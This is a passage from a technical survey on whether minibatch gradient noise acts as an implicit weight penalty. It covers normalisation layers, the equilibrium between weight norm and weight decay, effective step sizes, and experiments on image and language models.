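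Corlouer and colleagues conclude that noise changes the timing of learning but not its basic course. As in least squares, two runs stopped at the same time may therefore differ only because one has got further in learning, not because noise adds a lasting penalty.

Their result is compatible with that of Pesme and colleagues because noise can affect different things in the two settings. Pesme and colleagues have fewer examples than features, so many functions fit the data, and the starting imbalance helps determine which one training reaches. In the setting of Corlouer and colleagues, only one linear map has zero loss. Noise could still change how the layers share that map, but the analysis rules this out by assuming balanced layers.

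## Networks with normalisation layers, where noise increases the weight norm

Most image and language models contain normalisation layers, which make the loss independent of the overall size of many weights. Gradient noise then increases the norm of those weights, whereas label noise in the two-weight model reduced it. The effective coefficient is negative, and the norm keeps growing unless explicit weight decay offsets it.

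### Why every gradient is perpendicular to the weights

A normalisation layer standardises its inputs. Batch normalisation, for example, takes one unit's scores for the examples in a batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 10, 20 and 30. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 therefore changes nothing in the rest of the network. Layer normalisation standardises across the units of a layer instead, so the loss stays the same only if we scale the whole weight matrix by the same factor.

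Let w be a set of weights with this property, called scale invariance, so that L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0. Moving along w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. The gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. If w is twice as long, it has to move twice as far to turn through the same angle, so the gradient is half as large. Both facts hold for the loss on each minibatch, so they also hold for the gradient noise.

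Gradient flow always moves at right angles to w, which leaves ‖w‖ unchanged. A step of finite size does not. The old weights and the step are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so for a minibatch gradient g, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Weight decay multiplies ‖w‖² by about 1 − 2ηλ at each step. The λ that would produce the same change is therefore

λ = −η‖g‖²/(2‖w‖²).

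On average, ‖g‖² is the squared norm of the full gradient plus the variance of the gradient noise. Full-batch gradient descent therefore also increases the weight norm, but in stochastic gradient flow only the noise increases it.

This coefficient describes the norm in a single run, not the average weight vector over many runs. If the gradient is pure zero-mean noise, that average doesn't move. Each run's vector gets longer, but the vectors point in increasingly different directions.

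### The balance with weight decay

Let G be the mean squared minibatch gradient when ‖w‖ = 1. At other norms it is G/‖w‖², so the noise coefficient is −ηG/(2‖w‖⁴), which fades quickly as the weights grow. With explicit weight decay λ, the norm stops changing when the two coefficients cancel:

‖w‖⁴ = ηG/(2λ).

For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1, this gives ‖w‖⁴ = 100 and a norm of about 3.2.

Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, derived this fourth-root law from a simple model of the gradients. (The paper writes the penalty as λ‖w‖², but its update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ per step, so its λ is the same as ours.) Learning depends on how fast the direction of w changes, and an update turns a long vector less than a short one. Van Laarhoven defines the effective step size as η/‖w‖². The table shows how this step size changes from a starting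 norm of 1, with G held at 1.

| Steps | Norm, no decay | Effective step, no decay | Norm, λ = 0.0005 | Effective step, λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.022 | 2.1 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 0.0071 | 3.1 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 6.7 | 0.0022 | 3.2 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.9 | 0.0007 | 3.2 | 0.010 |

Without weight decay, the weight norm grows as the fourth root of the number of steps and the effective step size keeps falling. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that the effective step size fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs in a network with batch normalisation.

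### What weight decay changes

Unlike in a network without normalisation, a ridge penalty here does not favour some functions over others, because the network can represent the same functions with arbitrarily small weights. The penalised loss has no minimum, because shrinking w always reduces the penalty without changing the fit, and the loss is undefined at w = 0.

Ridge-regularised gradient flow shrinks ‖w‖ as e^(−λt), while the direction turns at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖². The flow therefore passes through the same directions in the same order as gradient flow without a penalty, but sooner. With λ = 0.0005 and a starting norm of 1, it reaches at t = 1,000 the direction that unpenalised flow reaches at t ≈ 1,718.

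In noisy training, λ sets the effective step size. Substituting the equilibrium norm gives

η/‖w‖² = (2ηλ/G)^½,

so stronger weight decay makes the network take larger steps. Doubling η and halving λ leaves the effective step size unchanged and only makes the weights longer. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, call the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. From their experiments they conclude that a network trained for long enough at constant η and λ settles into a distribution of functions that depends only on this product.

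At each step, w turns through an angle of η‖g‖/‖w‖. At equilibrium this angle equals (2ηλ)^½, which does not depend on G. In the example it is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees.

All this applies only to the scale-invariant weights. Networks usually have others, such as those of the output layer, and a penalty on them can still restrict the function the network computes.

### How long equilibrium takes

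The norm and the direction reach equilibrium at different speeds. Li, Lyu and Arora show that under stochastic gradient flow ‖w‖² obeys an equation with no random term of its own. If G is constant, every run has the same norm at every time, and *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2022) gives the solution. After k steps, the gap between ‖w‖⁴ and its equilibrium value is e^(−4ηλk) times its initial size. In the example, the gap falls by a factor of e every 5,000 steps.

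The direction has to spread over all the solutions that fit the data. General bounds for noisy gradient descent allow this to take a time exponential in 1/η, far longer than anyone trains. Li, Lyu and Arora conjectured that normalised networks with weight decay need only about 1/(ηλ) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Li, Wang and Yu proved this in part. As ηλ goes to zero, with η shrinking at least in proportion to λ, the distribution of w/‖w‖ after

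ln[1 + (2λ/η)(e^(2T) − 1)]/(4ηλ)

steps approaches a limit that depends only on T and the starting point. As T grows, the influence of the starting point disappears. The proof assumes that training starts near the set of minima, that the minima of unit norm form a single connected and bounded surface, and that noise can push the weights in every direction along it. The theorem doesn't say how large T must be for a given network, so it fixes how the time scales with η and λ but not the number of steps.

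Without weight decay, the direction follows the same limiting process but exponentially more slowly. If w starts at the equilibrium norm in our example, the sum of the squared angles through which it turns reaches 10 after 100,000 steps with weight decay. Without weight decay, the norm grows and each turn is smaller than the last, so the sum takes about 2.4 trillion steps to reach 10.

Li, Wang and Yu also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.8 and λ = 0.0005. The norm and the accuracy settled within 100 epochs. They then took networks from different points in this run and trained each further at a very small step size. Networks taken later reached higher final test accuracy, even among those taken long after the norm had stopped changing, so a steady norm is a poor sign that training has finished.

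### The ideal-gas comparison

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, describe where the direction settles. Suppose the gradient noise at unit norm has the same variance σ² in all d − 1 directions perpendicular to w. The probability density of a direction is then proportional to e^(−L/T), where T acts as a temperature:

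T = ησ²/(2‖w‖²) = [ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))]^½.

If we treat λ as pressure and ‖w‖²/2 as volume, the equilibrium norm satisfies the ideal gas law, pressure × volume = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2. Stronger weight decay shrinks the weights and raises the temperature T. For a simple simulated loss, the average excess loss is proportional to T, so quadrupling λ doubles the excess loss. An ordinary ridge penalty raises the training loss by moving the solution, whereas weight decay here leaves the best direction unchanged and raises the loss by increasing the fluctuations around it.

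They tested this on small convolutional and residual networks with every trainable weight scale-invariant. One of these, a ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. The measured norms followed the fourth-root law closely except at large η and λ, where they were too large. Stochastic gradient flow omits the full gradient's contribution to the norm. Putting it back replaces the noise variance by

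noise variance + average squared norm of the full gradient,

which is the G of the Pythagoras argument, and the corrected predictions fitted better. The value of G has to come from measurement, though, because it varied with the training settings, mainly with ηλ.

They also measured the noise coefficient by rescaling the weights to a fixed norm after every step. The average shrinkage this requires corresponds to λ = ηG/(2‖w‖⁴), which is equal and opposite to the noise coefficient. The measured values were again close to the prediction.

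A further test used entropy, a measure of how widely the weights spread. The gas analogy predicts how much more strongly entropy responds to η than to λ, and in the ResNet-18 the prediction was accurate to within about 3%. The largest error across the four setups was 23%. The same prediction follows from the fourth-root law if the distribution of directions depends only on ηλ, so this result supports Li, Lyu and Arora's claim as much as it supports the gas analogy.

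In a more ordinary ResNet-18, about 1% of the weights were not scale-invariant, so the gradients were no longer exactly perpendicular to the full weight vector. The formula consistently underestimated the norm.

### When the weights become too small

The equilibrium depends on the gradients staying large. If a network can fit all its training data, the gradient and its noise shrink, as in the diagonal networks with clean labels, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues saw this in a wider ResNet-18 at small effective step sizes, where the norm began to fall after about 100,000 steps.

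Small weights make training unstable because the curvature of a scale-invariant loss grows as 1/‖w‖². Li, Lyu and Arora trained a residual network with full batches on 1,000 images. It easily reached perfect training accuracy but did not keep it, and the loss kept jumping between zero and high values.

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, turn this into a lower limit on the norm. Gradient descent is stable only if η times the largest curvature is at most 2. If ρ is the largest curvature at unit norm, ‖w‖ must therefore be at least (ηρ/2)^½. Combining this limit with the equilibrium norm gives a limit on weight decay,

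ηλ ≤ 2G/ρ².

In our example, training is stable if ρ is at most 200. Li, Zhou and Xu found that stronger weight decay caused more frequent jumps in the loss of a 187-million-parameter transformer and a ResNet-50. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the jumps appeared only with batch or layer normalisation.

### Gradients late in training

Training runs usually lower the step size towards the end, which moves the equilibrium. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, writes the balance as a ratio:

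‖g‖/‖w‖ = (2λ/η)^½.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with constant η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, this ratio started at a different value in each normalised layer but soon settled near the predicted 0.045 in all of them. As the step size falls, the predicted ratio rises, so the weights shrink and the gradients grow. In a 120-million-parameter language model, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training.

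Suppose η drops from 0.1 to 0.001 in the earlier example. The effective step size immediately falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, then rises to 0.001 as the norm shrinks from 3.2 to its new equilibrium of 1. The gap between ‖w‖⁴ and its equilibrium value now takes 500,000 steps to fall by a factor of e, so real runs end before the norm gets that low. Defazio's measured ratios still lagged behind the target at the end of training.

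Defazio proposes lowering λ in proportion to η, which keeps the equilibrium norm fixed. This removed most of the late rise in the language model's gradients and gave a lower loss. In the ResNet-50, it removed the sudden rise at the end of training but not a slower rise throughout.

The language model is a harder case for the theory because few of its linear layers feed directly into a normalisation layer. Defazio treated every linear layer except the output layer as normalised. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025) disputes that perpendicular updates explain the norm in such models. Chou trained an image transformer with AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each component of the gradient, and after every step removed whatever the perpendicular part of the update had added to the norm. This barely changed the norm, and accuracy was 77.15% instead of 77.45%.

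Chou proposes that updates are simply independent of the weights once training has settled. The squared norm is then

‖w‖² ≈ ηC/(2λ),

where C is the mean squared size of an update before multiplication by η. For plain SGD this is the same balance as before, without any need for normalisation. With AdamW, C hardly depends on ‖w‖, so the norm follows a square-root law instead of a fourth-root law.

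Momentum may make Chou's experiment less decisive than it seems. AdamW averages recent gradients, typically keeping 90% of the old average at each step, so each update is correlated with earlier updates that are already part of the weights. If successive gradients are independent, this correlation accounts for 18/19 of the growth in ‖w‖², and the squared size of the update for only 1/19. Chou's procedure removes only the squared-size part, so it would lower the norm by only about 3% even if every gradient were perpendicular to the weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) includes this correlation in a general formula for the equilibrium norm, which depends on the optimiser only through the size of its updates and the correlations between them.

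*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) derives the same kind of equilibrium by assuming that updates are perpendicular to the weights, either because of normalisation or, on average, because of randomness. According to the paper, the simple formula does not accurately predict weight norms in practice.

### Removing the noise along a symmetry

Scale invariance is one example of a symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the loss the same. Gradient noise has no component along a symmetry. In *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise*, Menon, Stromme and Vacher (2026) study the effect of this by weakening or removing the noise along the symmetry in Langevin dynamics, dx = −∇f dt + √2 dW, where f is the loss and the noise is originally equally strong in every direction.

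Rotations in the plane show the effect. Let f depend only on the distance ‖x‖ from the origin. The points that rotations can reach from x, called its orbit, form a circle of circumference 2π‖x‖. In ordinary Langevin dynamics, kicks along the circle carry x slightly outwards, again by Pythagoras, and on average they push the radius out at rate 1/‖x‖. Without those kicks the outward push disappears. The distribution of x is then the same as if we had kept all the noise and added an inward drift,

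−x/‖x‖².

The pull is thus measured relative to ordinary Langevin dynamics. For f = ‖x‖²/2, it reduces the mean squared radius at equilibrium from 2 to 1. The equivalent ridge coefficient is λ = 1/‖x‖², which grows as x approaches the origin, so no fixed λ reproduces the pull.

In general, the added drift is minus the gradient of the logarithm of the orbit's volume, so it pushes the weights towards points with smaller orbits. If the noise has strength α across the orbits and β along them, the drift is multiplied by α² − β². Points with small orbits need not have small weights. For example, when the loss of a symmetric matrix depends only on its eigenvalues, the orbit's volume is proportional to the product of the differences between eigenvalues, so the drift pulls the eigenvalues together.

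The theorem requires the symmetries to preserve distances, as rotations and reflections do, and to leave the loss, both noise strengths and the initial distribution unchanged. A Gaussian initial distribution with equal variance in every direction meets the last condition. When these conditions hold, the two processes have the same distribution at each time, though their individual paths differ.

The theorem also has smoothness conditions, and α and β may differ only within a bounded region that stays away from points with degenerate orbits, such as the origin in the plane. It therefore does not cover removing the noise along the orbits everywhere, as in the calculation above. Menon and colleagues leave that case open for general symmetries.

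Normalised networks fall outside it too, because rescaling the weights changes distances. The orbit of w is the ray from the origin through w, so the noise has no radial component and is entirely perpendicular to w. In the rotation example, the perpendicular noise is removed instead. Noise with no component along the orbit therefore increases the norm in a normalised network, but under rotations it gives a smaller norm than ordinary Langevin dynamics would.

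## What has been measured in image and language models

Experiments on image and language models support the idea that gradient noise can regularise training, but they don't show that it acts as a penalty on the weight norm. Most measured accuracy, activations or predictions instead. Much of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2024, and all the models were small by current standards. The largest language model discussed here has 162 million weights.

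### Replacing the noise with a penalty

If noise acts as a penalty, replacing the noise with that penalty should give the same result. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), using a ResNet-18 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They used the penalty from the modified loss, η/4 times the average squared norm of the minibatch gradients, and computed it over fixed blocks of images so that it added no randomness.

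SGD with batches of 128 reached a validation accuracy of 95.70%. Full-batch training with the same settings reached 75.42%, but it took only 300 steps, while SGD took 117,000. With 3,000 steps and a higher step size, accuracy rose to 87.36%. Clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, raised it to 93.85%. More than nine tenths of the gap had therefore closed before the penalty came in. The rest depended on the penalty and the step size together:

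| Peak step size | Without gradient penalty | With gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93.85% | 94.70% |
| 0.8 | 93.75% | 95.54% |

The coefficient of the penalty is proportional to the step size η. Adding the same penalty to SGD barely changed its accuracy (95.81%), which is consistent with SGD already applying it implicitly.

These runs still flipped and cropped the images at random. To remove that noise too, Geiping and colleagues trained on ten fixed, altered copies of each image. Full-batch training with the penalty then reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD on the same images reached 95.20%. Simpler kinds of noise did not reproduce the benefit of minibatches. In the 300-step runs, adding independent noise to the full gradient lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplicative noise raised it only to 79.25%.

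The experiment supports a penalty on gradients, which need not shrink the weights. Most weights in a ResNet-18 feed into batch normalisation. For such a set of weights w, the mean squared minibatch gradient is G/‖w‖², with G measured at ‖w‖ = 1 as before. The penalty is then ηG/(4‖w‖²), and its gradient along w is

−(ηG/(2‖w‖⁴)) w.

This is a ridge term with λ = −ηG/(2‖w‖⁴), the same negative coefficient we found for noise in normalised networks. The explicit penalty therefore pushes the weights outward as the noise does. Geiping and colleagues also kept ordinary weight decay of 0.0005, so the experiment does not show that noise could replace weight decay.

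### Weight decay that keeps the noise going

Minibatch noise fades as a network fits its training data. With the cross-entropy loss, standard for classification, a network that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, propose that weight decay helps by stopping this growth, so that the loss levels off above zero and the noise continues.

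In one set of experiments, ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with different step sizes for 250 epochs, and the step size was then lowered to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same ridge coefficient λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that started with large steps had lower test error. Their ridge-penalised loss was therefore also the same, so it cannot explain the difference in test error.

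D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the noise instead penalises the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. On average, the network's outputs would then settle at those of a stationary point of

L + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ησ²‖J‖².

Here σ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the outputs, and it goes to zero as the network approaches a perfect fit. For the squared loss at an exact fit, ‖J‖² averaged over examples is the Hessian trace, so this penalty is close to the one from label noise.

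The effect of a Jacobian penalty on the weight norm depends on the network. For an output uv, ‖J‖² is u² + v², which is the squared weight norm. For an output uvz, ‖J‖² is u²v² + u²z² + v²z², so doubling all the weights multiplies ‖J‖² by 16. If weights are followed by normalisation, doubling them divides their part of ‖J‖² by four, so the penalty favours larger weights.

On Tiny-ImageNet, D'Angelo and colleagues varied η and λ and evaluated the network at a moving average of its weights. Test error and the Jacobian norm depended mainly on the product ηλ. The Jacobian norm fell steadily as ηλ rose, while test error was lowest near ηλ = 0.005. This agrees with the conjecture, but normalised networks should depend mainly on ηλ in any case, because it sets their effective step size at equilibrium. When they lowered the step size at the end instead of averaging the weights, the trend in the Jacobian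 norm across initial step sizes reversed, which does not fit the conjecture. They suggest that the change in step size and weight decay altered the noise and therefore the solution.

Weight decay can also reduce curvature without minibatch noise. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with full batches on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a fully connected network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the largest curvature settled near 80, below the usual stability limit, 2/η − λ, of 99.98. For the squared loss near an exact fit, the largest curvature is approximately the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian multiplied by its transpose, so some of the Jacobian's shrinkage under weight decay may not come from noise. In convolutional networks, however, weight decay mainly damped the oscillations in curvature and did not lower its level in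 this way. The effect may therefore not carry over to the ResNets of D'Angelo and colleagues. Full-batch runs of those ResNets at the same η and λ would help to settle whether it does.

### Large steps and sparse features

Noise can persist without weight decay if the steps are too large for the loss to keep falling. In diagonal linear networks, the coefficient from minibatch noise is proportional to the loss, so it stops fading when the loss levels off. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, argue that SGD then behaves like full-batch gradient descent with constant label noise. They conjecture that this noise shrinks the parts of the Jacobian not needed to fit the data.

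Andriushchenko and colleagues trained DenseNet-100, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with batches of 256 and no weight decay. They measured the average share of hidden units that were active on an image, counting highly correlated units as one. Near the output, this share was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or data augmentation, test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. Keeping the step size large for longer made the features sparser and lowered the test error, but they leave open whether the sparsity caused the improvement.

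Sparse activations do not require small weights. In a two-layer network with 100 ReLU units, trained on 12 points, the rank of the Jacobian fell because units became inactive, not because their weights went to zero. A ReLU unit that is inactive on every training example receives no gradient, so neither the loss nor the noise can move its weights, whereas a ridge penalty would keep shrinking them.

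The DenseNet experiments compared step sizes, which change both the noise and the training dynamics, so they do not isolate the effect of noise. The evidence that noise is necessary comes from diagonal linear networks, a simpler model in which Andriushchenko and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally reach the sparsest solution.

### Neurons that vanish or become identical

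Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, then examined the weights. They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than about 10% of their norms. Larger step sizes generally left fewer independent neurons.

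Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps at a step size of 0.1, but runs that kept this step size for longer before lowering it to 0.01 ended with higher test accuracy and fewer independent neurons. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the slow recovery from collapse seen in the two-weight model. In a two-layer linear network trained on noisy examples, the weakest directions collapse. These mostly reflect errors in the data, so the delay improves predictions.

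We would expect a ridge penalty to produce vanishing neurons, but not identical ones. If we replace a linear neuron with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v by two copies, each with weights u/√2 and v/√2, their combined output is still uv times the input and the sum of the squared weights is still u² + v². The ridge penalty is therefore the same for one neuron as for two identical ones. Noise can make different neurons more similar, as label noise did in the networks Gatmiry and colleagues studied.

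In the theory, the strength of the attraction depends on η/B, so smaller batches should have the same effect as larger steps. But Chen and colleagues found that the number of independent neurons changed in complex ways with batch size, so part of the effect of large steps may not come from noise.

### Training on each example once

All these image experiments used many passes over the same data. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared this with training that uses each example about once.

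| Network | Data for about one pass | Data for many passes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images | 50,000 of these images |
| ConvNext-T | ImageNet | A tenth of ImageNet |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

(The "one-pass" ImageNet runs in fact made ten passes with random changes to the images.)

With repeated data, large batches did better at first, but smaller batches eventually reached a lower test loss. With fresh data, larger batches did better after any given number of steps. Small batches still save computation. On CIFAR-5m, they did better for the same number of examples processed because they allow more steps.

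Vyas and colleagues then reduced the noise partway through one-pass training. For GPT-2, they raised the batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps (60% of the run). The loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, shifted to the right. The small-batch run had followed the same course more slowly, much as Corlouer and colleagues found in deep linear networks. Switching from large batches to small ones quickly raised the loss to a curve like that of a small-batch run.

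Networks with equal losses can make different predictions, so the study also compared the probabilities that the networks assigned to each possible answer. After the noise was reduced, the formerly noisy network's probabilities differed from those of a low-noise network at the same loss by about as much as those of two low-noise networks with different random seeds differed from each other. On CIFAR-5m, this also held when the runs started from the same weights.

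"The same solution" here means the same loss and similar predictions. Vyas and colleagues say that the simplest version of the claim fails for the weights, partly because a network can swap its hidden units without changing its output. Noise could therefore have changed how much each layer contributes to the output without affecting any of these measurements.

Regularisation can also help in one-pass training. On CIFAR-5m, a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss. But the benefit may come from weight decay's effect on the size of the steps, as D'Angelo and colleagues found for language models. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText for 50,000 steps using the AdamW optimiser. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the final training loss, whereas a penalty that restricts the model would normally raise it. The gap between training and validation loss was close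 to zero even without weight decay.

To test the explanation, they trained without weight decay but adjusted the step size so that η/‖θ‖ matched the runs with weight decay. This reproduced the whole loss curve of those runs. They had to use 32-bit precision, because training without weight decay diverged in the 16-bit format common for language models.

### Why repeated data makes a difference

The two-weight model suggests how noise can matter with repeated data but have no detectable effect on predictions after one pass. When label noise stops, the output returns to its target but the weights stay balanced, so comparing only predictions would show no lasting effect.

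A change in balance can alter the predictions when there are fewer examples than features, as Pesme and colleagues showed for diagonal linear networks. The change would not affect the final predictions if there were enough data to determine every coefficient.

The GPT-2 experiments fit this explanation, though they do not prove it for non-linear networks. The repeated dataset had about 0.8 tokens per weight. In the switching experiment, the run with batches of 512 saw about 5 billion tokens, or 40 per weight. Vyas and colleagues found that runs on repeated data at first followed the one-pass curves closely, and that small batches gained their advantage only after the large-batch runs had levelled off.

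The advantage of small batches when data is repeated does not necessarily come from randomness. Geiping and colleagues obtained most of it with longer training and gradient clipping, and the rest with a deterministic penalty.

### Noise under Muon

Zero-mean gradient noise does not change SGD's expected step at a given point, but it can change that of Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices. Without momentum, Muon sets every non-zero singular value of the gradient matrix to 1 before taking the step. For a single number, this keeps only the sign of the gradient.

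Suppose the gradient is 0.1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The noisy gradient is positive slightly more often than negative, so its sign averages 0.080. For a gradient of 0.2, the average is 0.159. Without noise, both gradients would give a step of 1. Noise therefore makes the expected step roughly proportional to the gradient, as long as the gradient is small compared with the noise.

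Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, use this to explain how batch size affects what Muon learns. Consider a two-layer linear network, with a the current amplitude of one singular direction and s its target. Starting from balanced and aligned layers, and up to a rescaling of time, they obtain

da/dt = √a for full batches, until a reaches s,

da/dt = √a (s − a) for strong noise.

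Under full-batch training from a start near zero, a direction with s = 0.25 reaches half its target in half the time that a direction with s = 1 takes. With strong noise, it takes twice as long as the s = 1 direction. Noise thus restores the order of gradient flow, in which the strongest directions are learned first. In simulations with 10 × 10 matrices and a target of rank five, single-example batches produced this order and full batches did not.

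This change in the expected step adds no ridge penalty (λ = 0). If the noise is symmetric, the average step is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so there is no constant pull on the weights towards zero. In a two-layer diagonal network, the averaged flow also preserves |u| − |v| for each pair of weights, whereas a ridge penalty would shrink it.

The noise can still change which solution training finds. Jacobs and Burkholz prove that, from a very small initialisation, the averaged flow on a diagonal network with N layers selects the exact fit with the smallest Σ|βⱼ|^(1+1/N). The exponent is 1.5 for two layers and 1.05 for 20, so with 20 layers the sum is close to an L1 penalty. In a 20-layer test with 40 examples, 100 features and a target with five non-zero coefficients, training with single-example batches recovered the target, while full-batch training fitted the data with many non-zero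 coefficients.

For larger networks, they measured effective rank, which is high when a matrix's singular values are similar in size and low when a few dominate. They trained DeiT-small, an image transformer, on ImageNet with total batch sizes from 256 to 6,144. Smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every step size tested. In the matrix that determines which parts of an image attend to which, effective rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest.

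The effect in a language model was much smaller. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a Llama-type model with 162 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens, using batch sizes including 256 and 1,024.

| Batch size | Step size | Total effective rank | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Base | 42,928 | 40.79% |
| 1,024 | Base | 43,182 | 40.18% |
| 1,024 | Four times the base | 43,048 | 40.78% |

At the base step size, the larger batch raised the total effective rank by 0.6%. But the larger-batch run took a quarter as many steps, so the two runs differed in training time as well as noise. Raising the step size in proportion to the batch size keeps the training time equal and reduces the difference in rank to 0.3%, with almost no difference in accuracy.

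Effective rank cannot tell us whether noise shrinks the weights, because multiplying a whole matrix by 0.1 leaves its effective rank unchanged.

### No fitted L2 coefficient

No study discussed here fits an effective L2 coefficient to the minibatch noise of a trained image or language model. Two sets of experiments from earlier sections come closest. Rudoler and colleagues fitted a coefficient to dropout and found a poor match, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues made measurements in normalised networks that imply a negative coefficient.

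The method of Rudoler and colleagues could be adapted to plain SGD. Train at a constant step size until the weights settle into a stationary distribution, average them to get m, and compute the full-batch gradient there. The best-fitting coefficient is

λ = −m·∇L(m)/‖m‖².

If training also used explicit weight decay, we must subtract the weight decay coefficient from this value. In the two-weight model with label noise, the formula gives 3ησ²/4 for small steps, which matches the value we found for the mean weight. For weights followed by normalisation, the formula gives zero before the subtraction because the gradient is perpendicular to m, so we have to calculate their coefficient from the growth of the norm instead.

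The fitted λ means little unless −λm also accounts for most of ∇L(m). Checking this layer by layer would help, because even two-layer linear networks usually have a different coefficient in each layer. As with dropout, a stronger test would be to retrain from the same initial weights for the same training time, with the fitted λ in place of the noise, and compare the weight norms and predictions.
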